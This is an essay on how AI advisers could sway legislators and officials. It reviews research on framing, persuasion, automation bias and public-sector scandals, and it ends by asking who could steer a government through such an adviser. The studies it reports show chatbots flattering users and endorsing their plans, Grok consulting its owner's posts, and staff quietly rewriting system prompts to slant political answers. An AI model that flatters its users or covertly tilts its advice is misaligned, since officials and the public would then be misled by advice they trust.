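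These researchers disagree about whether politicians are a little better or a little worse than everyone else. An adviser's power depends more on how much politicians move at all, and in the largest of the tests on parliamentarians they moved 39 points. Politicians' age and sex do not explain the pattern, because most of the differences and similarities remained when Sheffer and colleagues compared the members with citizens of similar age and the same sex.

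In Linde and Vis's study, votes seemed to matter more than policy in setting the Dutch members' reference point. If that holds elsewhere, a briefing that describes a choice by the seats it would lose may lead to more risk-taking than one that describes it by the hospitals it would close. A chatbot that adds a paragraph on electoral consequences may therefore change how a minister reads the rest of the page, even though the paragraph doesn't address whether the policy works.

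### Figures that a politician would rather not see

Framing works on people who have no firm opinion, but politicians who do have one may misread the evidence itself. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) surveyed all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark, of whom 954 answered. Danish councils run schools, child care and care for the elderly, and councillors argue constantly about whether private firms should provide such services.

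Some councillors saw figures for parents' satisfaction at two imaginary schools. At the first, 47 parents were satisfied and 9 were not; at the second, 107 were satisfied and 32 were not. The second school had more satisfied parents, but the first performed better because a higher share of its parents, 84 per cent, were satisfied. Other councillors saw a similar table about road maintenance.

When the schools or contractors were identified only by letters, between 73 and 77 per cent of the councillors picked the better one, and their politics made no clear difference. Other councillors saw the same figures with the labels "public" and "private". Of those whose views the figures supported, 84 to 98 per cent answered correctly, compared with 38 to 61 per cent of those whose views the figures contradicted most, a range that starts below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

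The labels had a clear effect in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, where a public road contractor did better, the effect went in the same direction but could have been due to chance. The effect was slightly weaker among Danish citizens who took the same tests two years later, but not significantly different from the effect among councillors.

Baekgaard and colleagues expected more evidence to make an unwelcome conclusion harder to avoid. To test this, they showed councillors one, three or five lines of results for patients recovering from injuries. In every line the same provider had the higher success rate, about 83 per cent against 75. The extra lines did not reduce the bias and may have made it worse. Councillors who saw five lines relied more on their prior views than those who saw one, though this was clear only when the private provider did better, and the citizens showed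 no such change. One possible reason is that five lines require more arithmetic, and a tired reader falls back on what she expects to find. A chatbot that gives a doubtful minister more tables may therefore not help her reach a more accurate conclusion.

The figures were invented, nothing was at stake, and respondents could not answer "don't know". A councillor deciding whether to close a real school might check the sums, or might work harder to find fault with them. Most Danish councillors are part-time politicians, too. But the tables were far simpler than most ministerial briefings, and each had only one correct reading.

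Christensen and Moynihan point out that politicians, like other people, play down the importance of information that does not suit them, as well as misreading it. A minister may read the school figures correctly and then decide that parents' satisfaction was never a good measure. In *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, they report that politicians resist attempts to correct this habit more than the general public does.

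All this limits what an AI adviser can achieve by presenting contrary facts. A dishonest adviser could also exploit it easily, because adding a label to accurate figures can be enough to make some readers misread them. An aide could use the same finding honestly by asking for a table that calls the providers A and B, and identifying them only after the minister has said which performs better.

### A few minutes with a chatbot

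Unlike a table, a conversation lets the reader ask questions. In early 2025, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, asked 1,500 people recruited online about four American policy proposals each. Some questions, chosen at random, came with a chat box connected to a model. The researchers had picked models whose own answers on the topic were extreme, but the conversations were meant for finding information. Two-thirds of the participants' messages asked for information, and only 3.5 per cent asked for the chatbot's opinion.

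People who used the chat box were 5 percentage points more likely to give the same answer on the proposal as the model. The effect was 7 points on immigration and 8 on the police. Aldahoul and colleagues consider this at least comparable to the effect of advertising in presidential campaigns. It is far smaller than the 39 points in the disease problem, but most Americans already have a view on immigration and policing.

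Some of the movement may have come from thinking about the question for longer rather than from the chatbot. The researchers made the chat group spend at least three minutes on a question, and the typical participant took almost four, while people without a chatbot typically answered in 16 seconds. Participants also answered straight after the chat, and the researchers note that other kinds of political persuasion usually fade quickly. If the effect of chatbots fades too, an AI briefing the night before a vote would matter more than one a month earlier.

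A model can also change people's opinions with a text that gives only facts. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, asked 1,912 Americans to read accurate summaries of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and a 1968 student campaign for courses on the history of ethnic minorities. Readers then answered questions about related issues today, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

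| Summary | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with a conservative slant on request | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, with no slant requested | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, with a liberal slant on request | 3.67 |

The ordinary summary moved readers by a tenth of a point, or 0.14 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random reader of that summary would be more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia about 54 times in 100. Shu and colleagues describe the change as a shift from a moderate position towards a somewhat liberal one. This makes it sound larger than it is, because both groups' averages lie about halfway between those positions.

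The result still matters for advice because nobody had asked for a slant in the ordinary summary, yet the gap between it and Wikipedia was about half as large as the gap that the deliberately liberal summary produced. The liberal summary moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, while the deliberately conservative one had a clear effect only on conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may write less convincingly against its own political lean. If so, a minister's staff who ask a model for the best case on each side may get a weaker case for the side it leans against.

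People move more easily when they know little about the subject. Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington and her colleagues gave Democrats and Republicans a chatbot with a liberal bias, a conservative bias or none, without telling them it might be biased. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* explains that the researchers deliberately chose obscure topics, such as a wildlife law from 1900 and covenant marriage, a type of marriage offered in some American states that is harder to end than an ordinary one. Participants gave their opinions before and after using the chatbot to learn more about the topic. Those with a biased chatbot were more likely to move in its direction than those with a neutral one. According to GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*, the chatbots could nudge supporters of either party towards the other side's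 view.

Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* describes two studies with thousands of participants. In one, published in Nature, a short exchange with a chatbot changed voters' preferences about candidates as well as policies. The result for candidates is relevant to legislators because they, like voters, bring existing loyalties to the conversation.

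### When a flattering chatbot brings people together

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports an experiment in which a mildly flattering chatbot made people's choices more similar. Each of the 1,500 participants faced ten of 30 tasks, which covered an unusually wide range of decisions, from forecasting the stock market to supporting a public policy.

The chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but people who leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 of a standard deviation closer together than without a chat. The two sides moved clearly closer in ten of the tasks and clearly further apart in one. With a more flattering version of the chatbot, they ended up about as far apart as without a chat.

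Advice can produce this convergence and still steer the group as a whole. Suppose one minister wants to spend £30 million and another £70 million, and a chatbot tells both that £60 million is about right. If each moves halfway to that figure, they end up at £45 million and £65 million. The gap between them has halved, but their average has risen by £5 million towards the chatbot's figure. Polarisation and steering are separate quantities, so these findings are compatible with the 5-point shift that Aldahoul and colleagues measured.

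The advice also made participants more confident, by similar amounts whether or not a task had a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann found that choices improved on the tasks with a right answer, but they could not check this on the others. A minister's confidence is therefore poor evidence of good advice on a question of values, such as how much the present generation should pay to protect the next.

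### When good ratings change nothing

People can also admire advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants a chance to win £97 in a lottery. Each participant decided in advance how much of the prize would go to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided alone. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

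Participants rated ChatGPT much better than the human advisers. If ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a three-in-four chance that a random participant who used ChatGPT would trust their adviser more than a random participant who talked to a person. ChatGPT wrote eight times as many words and gave more facts and reasons. It also endorsed what the user was doing in 87 per cent of conversations, against 47 per cent for the human advisers, and never challenged anyone outright.

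Maier and colleagues found no significant difference among average donations after a talk with ChatGPT (£25.80), after a talk with a person (£28.30) and without advice (£30.40). This doesn't show that advice has no effect, because an effect could easily go undetected in groups of this size. The figures are consistent with ChatGPT lowering donations by about £10, a third of the average gift, or raising them by £1, compared with no advice.

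There is also good reason to expect little change. When asked directly to make the decision, the model gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations, it suggested an amount to about two-thirds of users, and those suggestions averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The model had adapted to the person it was talking to, so anyone who tested it alone would have wrongly predicted that it would push users strongly towards giving everything away.

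Models' political leanings, which also shift to suit the user, may have less effect in conversation than questionnaires suggest. Aldahoul and colleagues found that users moved toward a model's position, but most of their participants were asking for information. In the donation study, people had stated what they wanted before the conversation and then asked for advice about it. A minister who asks "what are the effects of this tax?" may therefore be influenced more by a model's leaning than one who asks "should I do what I am planning?", though these studies didn't compare the two questions directly.

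Participants who felt that their adviser agreed with them also thought it less manipulative, whether or not the adviser was human. Users therefore can't rely on their own impressions to detect manipulation. A user is more likely to suspect an adviser who openly contradicts her than one who agrees with her but leaves out the main objection.

### What is different about a legislator

The people who talked to these chatbots were members of the public, who answered alone and did not have to answer to a party. A legislator's party usually tells her how to vote, so on a bill with a settled party line, a chatbot could change her opinion without changing her vote. But party discipline also means that persuading whoever sets the line can change many votes at once. Suppose 60 of 100 members support a bill, and a chatbot changes one mind in twenty. If all 60 consult it and vote as they please, about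 three defect, which leaves enough votes to pass the bill. If they all follow one spokesman who consulted it, there is a one-in-twenty chance that he changes his mind and all 60 votes are lost. The average number of lost votes is three in both cases, but the bill is much more likely to fail when the members follow the spokesman.

Party loyalty can also make politicians resist advice because, like the Danish councillors, they may disregard evidence against the answer they know their side prefers. But firm beliefs do not remove the effect of labels. In the choice between economic plans, 70 per cent of politicians who opposed government intervention and 66 per cent of those who supported it picked whichever plan the researchers had called current policy, and the difference between the groups could be chance.

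Expertise ought to help legislators spot factual errors. A legislator who speaks for her party on energy and knows what a gas plant costs will notice when a chatbot gets the figure wrong. But she also votes on fisheries, adoption and data protection, where she may know little more than the participants in Fisher's experiment knew about their wildlife law. General political awareness is a poor substitute for knowledge of the subject. Aldahoul and colleagues expected chatbots to have less influence on people who followed politics closely or read more news, but found no sign of this. Knowing more can also make people better at defending what they already think. Baekgaard and colleagues cite earlier research in which biased reading was most common among politically knowledgeable people with strong views.

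In many offices, staff read the advice before the legislator does. A good aide adds missing facts, asks where a number came from and knows which claims will be refuted in committee, but she may also pass on a frame without noticing it. Researchers could measure this by giving the staff of many legislators the same evidence in one of two wordings, jobs saved or jobs lost, and comparing the notes they write for the legislators. If the notes differ depending on the wording the staff received, the staff have passed on the frame.

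An aide's editing may even strengthen a frame. Suppose a chatbot writes that a plan to rescue a factory "will lose 400 jobs", when it could have written that the plan keeps 200 of 600. The aide confirms the number and cuts the page to five lines, and this is the most striking of them. The minister then hears it from someone she has trusted for years and has no reason to ask who worded it.

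## Do officials defer too much to machine advice?

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, such as copying a model's figure even though the department's own table contradicts it, and errors of omission, such as missing a clause that a model's summary of a bill left out. The main experiments on public officials test only for errors of commission, but a policy briefing can lead to errors of omission at least as easily.

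### In a simulated cockpit

The distinction comes from aviation research. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told this group that the map and gauges were always right but the aid might not be.

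The table shows the average number of events that each group handled correctly. The figure of 6.0 follows from the others by subtraction.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid followed about two in three of its wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the gap between students with and without the aid should cause alarm about cockpit design. But those with the aid did worse only on the 12 events where it failed, and they did better over all 100 events.

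Each failure reduced users' accuracy by about four times as much as each correct prompt raised it. If people behaved the same way at any failure rate, the aid would reduce accuracy overall once it failed on more than about one event in five. A model that helps with nine briefings and misleads in the tenth could therefore still improve a department's average accuracy, but it could do more harm than good if the tenth briefing matters most.

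The students followed the aid even though they thought it could be wrong. On average, they guessed it was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found no measurable difference between people who worked alone and people who worked in pairs. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to work through, and an aide checking a minister's briefing is usually just as busy with other work. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one made a clear difference. Explaining the two kinds of error to them cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but left errors of omission unchanged.

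Unlike students, decision-makers have to answer for what they do. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether accountability changes how professional pilots use automation. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But the pilots who said they felt accountable, including for how they used the automation, double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. That feeling may not be the cause, since careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The study is still a reason to doubt that a minister will check a model's work just because she has to defend the policy in parliament.

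### Three teachers and a score

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, studied the question in the public sector with three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as school board members choosing which two of three teachers to keep after a trial period. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

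The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to choose which to believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc counted how many followed the score and dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

| Participants | Followed an algorithm's score | Followed an expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

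Whether the score came from an algorithm or an expert made almost no difference to the citizens. They are relevant here because volunteers without special training can sit on Dutch school boards. The combined results from the two citizen samples are compatible with anything from about two percentage points less deference to the algorithm to about four points more. The civil servants were clearly less willing to follow an algorithm than an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that none of the three studies shows automation bias.

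This is reassuring, but the task was narrow. Nobody knows which teacher was the weakest in the school board task, whereas following the aid against the gauges in the cockpit was always a mistake. About nine in ten participants overrode a score they had read was 95 per cent accurate and relied instead on a few sentences of unknown accuracy, so some of them may have deferred too little. The experiment also placed the contrary evidence in the same table as the score, where participants could hardly overlook it. It therefore could not test whether officials look for evidence that the machine did not supply.

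Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that pilots defer more because they have worked with reliable automation for years, while most of the participants in their studies had little experience of algorithms. They warn that deference could grow as officials get used to systems that are usually right.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

The second and third studies also tested selective adherence, the tendency to accept advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. For some participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. For others, all three teachers had typical Dutch surnames. If participants do show selective adherence, more of them should follow the low score when the teacher is El Amrani. The table gives the share of participants of Dutch descent who followed the low score.

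| Participants and source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, expert | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, expert | 10.7% | 7.1% |

With the algorithm and the expert combined, 12.3 per cent of the citizens followed the low score when the teacher had a Moroccan surname, compared with 8.6 per cent when she had a Dutch one. This difference is statistically significant only if we assume, as the researchers did in advance, that any bias would work against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. Nearly all of the difference came from the expert's scores, since the surname made a difference of only one percentage point with the algorithm.

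The difference between the two sources could be due to chance, so the study does not show that people use algorithms more fairly than they use expert advice. But it provides very little direct evidence of selective adherence to an algorithm. *What influence does AI have on public sector decision-makers?*, a summary by Busuioc's university, VU Amsterdam, still reports that the research found such evidence, and omits that the civil servants tended in the opposite direction.

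Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also describe Stevenson's 2018 study of real decisions. In 2011, Kentucky began to require judges to consider risk scores when deciding whether to hold defendants before trial. Judges at first released more people, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to override a low score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one. Stevenson used court records rather than an experiment, so the judges may have been responding to differences between cases that the records do not capture.

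Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think a scandal explains why the civil servants behaved differently from the citizens. Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm that took nationality into account to select childcare benefit recipients for fraud checks. A parliamentary report on the scandal appeared in December 2020, the government resigned in January 2021, and the civil servants answered the survey that February. A third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms.

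A comparison between two groups of civil servants supports this explanation, but so few people followed any score that the difference between the groups could be chance. Among those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent followed the expert, a gap that could easily be chance. Subtracting this group from the whole sample suggests figures of about 4 per cent and 8 or 9 per cent for the rest.

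The scandal could also explain why the civil servants were more lenient towards the teacher with the Moroccan surname, whatever the source of the score, because the public was angry about discrimination as well as algorithms. The civil servants may also have wanted to make a good impression, since a panel with links to the government had invited them and some may have guessed why one surname stood out. Professional training is another possible explanation, though Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point to earlier studies that found discrimination among trained officials.

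The design cannot separate these explanations, because both the kind of participant and the date changed between the second study and the third. Testing citizens again in February 2021 would have shown how much of the change was due to the date. The data also cannot show whether any effect of the scandal lasted.

### What officials bring to the advice

Prior beliefs other than prejudice also affect how people treat advice. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested how Dutch police officers respond when a recommendation conflicts with their experience. They gave 124 officers up to three invented emergencies each: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended where each officer should go to intercept the suspects.

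Some of the recommendations matched what officers had said in earlier interviews, and others conflicted with it. For example, officers expected people who rob cash machines to flee by motorway, so a spot near the motorway was the obvious choice. The officers rated their trust in the matching advice at about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and in the conflicting advice at about 4.9. Adding a short explanation of the recommendation had no significant effect on trust.

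Officers in the study by Selten and colleagues trusted advice slightly less when it conflicted with what they already thought, but they still rated their trust in it well above the middle of the scale. This is weaker than the paper's conclusion that officers trust only advice that confirms their views. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it, but the small difference in trust between confirming and conflicting advice goes with only about 10 per cent higher odds of following it.

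Discounting surprising advice can also be reasonable. When an experienced officer gets an implausible recommendation, it is evidence about the system's reliability as well as about the suspect. Whether her doubt is a bias depends on how often she and the system are each right, which an imaginary robbery case cannot show. The same habit helps her catch the system's errors when she knows better, but not errors she shares.

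How much people rely on AI advice depends on their familiarity with AI as well as their knowledge of the job. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to using it. Those with a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be.

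A minister who has used a chatbot for a few months, mostly with good results, may be in the group that relies on it too much. The Dutch civil servants also knew of algorithms, but many had heard about a notorious failure, so familiarity with AI can have opposite effects depending on what someone has seen it do. Horowitz and Kahn defend studying the general public by noting that junior military staff, not people in the White House, identify aircraft. For the same reason, their results are a weak guide to how senior politicians behave.

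Training may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found the academy's sample less prone to automation bias. It adds that the danger of military AI comes from senior commanders, who may choose a flawed system, as well as from the person at the screen. Horowitz and Kahn give an example from 2003, when Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. The automated system for telling friend from foe had failed, and the organisation's established practice was to leave decisions to the automatic settings, so a soldier who overrode them would have had to go against her training.

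### When an institution relies on a machine

In the Dutch benefits scandal, an algorithm flagged applications as high-risk, and tax officials checked them by hand, sometimes after asking the family for more documents. The authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, many of them of Moroccan, Turkish or Dutch Antillean origin. Some had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and bankruptcies, mental illness and broken families followed.

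The files don't show whether the officials deferred to the algorithm. The Dutch data protection authority found that the officials' own investigations were discriminatory, as was the automated selection. An official who confirmed a flag against a Turkish family may have trusted the machine, or may have suspected the family anyway. Distinguishing the two would have required giving officials matching files, some with a flag and some without, and comparing their decisions.

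The law also made small errors ruinous. For years, the tax authorities demanded that parents who had failed to prove a small part of their costs repay the full year's benefit, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019. Even an official who distrusted the algorithm would have had to apply that rule once she found a gap in the paperwork.

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used simple averaging, not AI in the modern sense, to look for overpaid benefits. It spread each person's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, evenly over the fortnights of the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits with no earnings. The calculation gave her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits, so she appeared to have hidden her wages. If she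 could not prove otherwise, the government claimed the benefits back, as it did from hundreds of thousands of people.

Before Robodebt, staff had looked into such discrepancies themselves, often by asking employers for pay records. The scheme saved money largely by removing that work, so in many cases no official remained to defer to the calculation or reject it. Ministers had made the decisive choice earlier, when they adopted the scheme. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had doubted in 2014 whether averaging was lawful, and that the cabinet approved the scheme the next year without learning of their advice. The cabinet's mistake resembles an error of omission, except that people, not a machine, had left out the warning.

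Experiments on individual deference cannot explain either scandal, because they measure how people respond to advice they have been given. In both countries, senior people had already decided which cases a machine would select, what counted as proof and who would have to supply it. A minister who consults an AI adviser may be making that kind of decision, and if she makes a mistake, every caseworker will apply it as a rule.

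The law tends to treat decisions as either automated or human. Ruschemeier and Hondrich argue that it relies on human decision-makers to ensure fairness and quality, and that automation bias undermines this. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the best-known European rule on automated decisions, does not cover systems that only support a human decision, according to their University of Hagen project page, *Automation Bias as a Legal Problem*. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

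In Britain, *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* looks for principles of administrative law that could regulate automation bias, but notes that the courts have not yet used them this way. European data protection law protects people whose cases are being decided, such as a family that loses its benefit. When a minister relies on a chatbot to choose a policy, no one's case is being decided yet, and the main check on her is parliament.

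### From a score to a briefing

Neither the Dutch civil servants nor the police officers got their advice from a language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in people who use AI, for instance in medical diagnosis, but says that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. It would therefore be unwise to apply the rates from the cockpit or the school board to a minister using a chatbot.

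Deference can be hard to measure because a briefing may have no right answer. A model's statement that the pension age is 66 is true or false, and an official who repeats it against the evidence has made an error of commission. But a recommendation to raise the age to 68 depends partly on how much the minister values lower taxes against longer retirement. If she accepts it, nobody can tell from the decision alone whether she deferred or agreed. One test would be to give similar officials equally accurate briefings from different models. If their decisions followed whichever model they happened to get, something other than the facts would be influencing them.

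A school board can only follow a score or reject it, but a minister can reject a model's recommendation and still rely on the rest of its advice. Suppose a model lists three ways to pay for social care and recommends a new levy, but the minister chooses another option on the list, higher income tax. In an experiment like the one with the teachers, her choice would count as overriding the advice, even though the model supplied all three options, the cost of each, and the reasons for considering only three. Officials could therefore rely heavily on a model in this way and still show the low rates of deference that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc measured.

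Okumura points out that a language model gives fluent explanations for its advice, which make the advice more credible, and can advise on almost any subject. An official may know the strengths and faults of a tool that only scores benefit claims, but she has less chance to learn those of a chatbot that advises her on subjects as different as fisheries and adoption.

Explanations can reduce excessive reliance as well as increase it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that they help when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If a briefing cites a section of an act, an aide can look it up in a minute. To check a claim that no cheaper option exists, she has to search for one, which is most of the work she gave the model. The easy checks are therefore mostly useful for catching errors of commission. Errors of omission take much more work to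 find, and Okumura cites earlier research which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about.

Feedback is slower too. A pilot who wrongly follows an aid may see the gauge in the red zone within seconds, but a minister who relies on a poor forecast of a housing subsidy may wait five years for the results. By then interest rates and the economy will have changed, and she will probably have left the post. Without feedback she cannot learn how far to trust the model, and her confidence may come to depend on how well its answers are written.

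### Losing the ability to check

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described how automation can erode the skills people need to step in when it fails. People maintain those skills by doing the routine work that automation takes over. Officials who let a model write their briefings could similarly lose the ability to notice a bad one.

The studies of Dutch officials may therefore be more reassuring than they should be. The police officers discounted odd recommendations because they had their own idea of where suspects go. They averaged 48 years old, and the civil servants who judged the teachers averaged 55. Most had learned their jobs long before AI could advise them. A recruit who has seen a recommendation before every decision may have no independent judgement to compare it with, and in the data she would simply appear to agree with the system.

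An official who relies on a machine's help may not notice what she has failed to learn. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work on language models in office tasks, in which people given fluent help felt strongly that they understood the material but learned the least. Japan's application for drafting parliamentary answers could have this effect. An official who writes an answer without it has to find out what the government has said before and why. One who picks the best of several drafts can finish in minutes without finding out either, and may then have to brief the minister when an opposition member asks something new.

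Losing a skill does not always harm the public. Few people regret that officials no longer add up columns of figures by hand, and officials could use time saved on drafting for checking. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, however, the aid did not free up capacity that improved students' other work. Students who had it followed the moving target no better than those without it and found the work just as difficult.

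The loss could also affect a whole department. If a ministry stops employing people who can estimate the cost of a pension reform, the minister can no longer ask for an independent second estimate, and rebuilding the team could take years. A department could track the decline by having staff write a few briefings a year without a model and asking specialists to mark them blind. For comparison, it would need briefings from before it began using a model, and a department that already uses one every day may have to find these in its archives.

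## Who could use an AI adviser to steer a government?

Anyone trying to steer a government through its AI adviser would have to change the advice without the people who receive it noticing. The company that owns the model could try this, as could a state with power over that company, an outsider who plants text for models to read, or the model itself, if it had aims of its own. Most of the public evidence is about owners, and much of it is about a single chatbot.

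### The owner

An owner can change a model's answers by training it further or by rewriting its *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives with each user's question. Training is slow and costly, but an employee can change a system prompt in minutes because it is ordinary text.

Elon Musk's company xAI has done this repeatedly with its chatbot, Grok. In June 2025, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix after it said that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Fortune (2025) reported that in early July xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate.

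The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the instructions xAI had used at different times. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May instructions but named the left under those of 6 July (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political*). By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, most of which concerned social issues such as abortion (FlowingData, 2025).

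The instructions therefore had a large but poorly aimed effect. In the same month Grok praised Hitler, and xAI apologised and withdrew the wording for a time. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati said of Grok, "It's not that easy to control," as quoted in eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*. An owner who wanted to tilt the advice on only one pension bill would need more precision than xAI showed. He would also have to trust his staff. In May 2025, a single employee added a line about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's instructions, and Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI disabled it.

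An owner's views can also reach users without anyone ordering it. When people asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk had written. According to xAI, in an explanation quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that, as xAI's product, it should align itself with the company. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI called this the wrong policy for a truth-seeking AI and promised to fix the underlying model. The news agency AFP found that Grok consulted Musk's posts only on certain questions. In a story carried by SpaceDaily, when Grok was asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, its answer included a warning that one candidate's plans "could conflict with Elon's vision". Users discovered this behavior because they could see the searches, but a preference absorbed in training would leave no such record.

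A ministry would not necessarily get the same slant, because xAI sells businesses a version of Grok without these instructions, and that version gave much more neutral answers in the Times test. But whoever sets up the ministry's system can write new instructions, and outsiders may never see them. Published instructions can also be incomplete. Willison noticed that xAI's published history of Grok's instructions was missing a line that the company blamed for the Hitler episode.

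A model may lean toward its owner's politics even if he isn't steering it. If Musk were using a model to help his political allies, it should treat them better than similar politicians he had not backed. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) tested this on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. They used a classifier to judge whether each sentence's author supported conservatives or liberals, and compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians with those on Wikipedia. The classifier rated nine in ten Republican biographies as more conservative than Wikipedia's, but only about half of the Democratic ones.

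Grokipedia's measured slant was strong and followed the politicians' ideology. Among politicians with voting records in Congress, the biographies of the most conservative moved furthest right and those of the most liberal moved left. Spending by the political fund of Musk, Grokipedia's owner, made no measurable difference. The biographies of 27 Republicans in races where the fund had spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races. That gap could easily be chance, although with so few politicians the test could rule out only an extra shift of more than half the usual one. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. The classifier also cannot distinguish endorsing a position from describing it.

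### A state with power over the owner

A state can influence a model through the rules its maker must obey. Chinese law requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Dunn notes that this law governs DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and that many British businesses, including high-street banks, use its models. He also watched a demonstration of a teaching tool, in the version sold to Chinese schools, in which an AI avatar discussed with a student how well the city government was doing.

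A British minister who asks a Chinese model about Taiwan can guess which way the answer will be biased and discount it, like the sceptical buyer in Milgrom's theory. She is less likely to suspect bias when she asks about port equipment or solar panels, where China also has interests. Dunn gives no evidence that DeepSeek slants such answers, and the content rules he quotes concern values rather than trade. The minister can also use another model, which a headteacher in China may not be free to do.

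The United States has used federal purchasing to influence how AI models behave. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on the models that federal agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), implements the order by requiring models to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Government Executive (2025) reported that agencies had to update their internal rules by 11 March 2026 and bring existing contracts into line. By May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) was instructing its staff to include both requirements in every new order for a language model.

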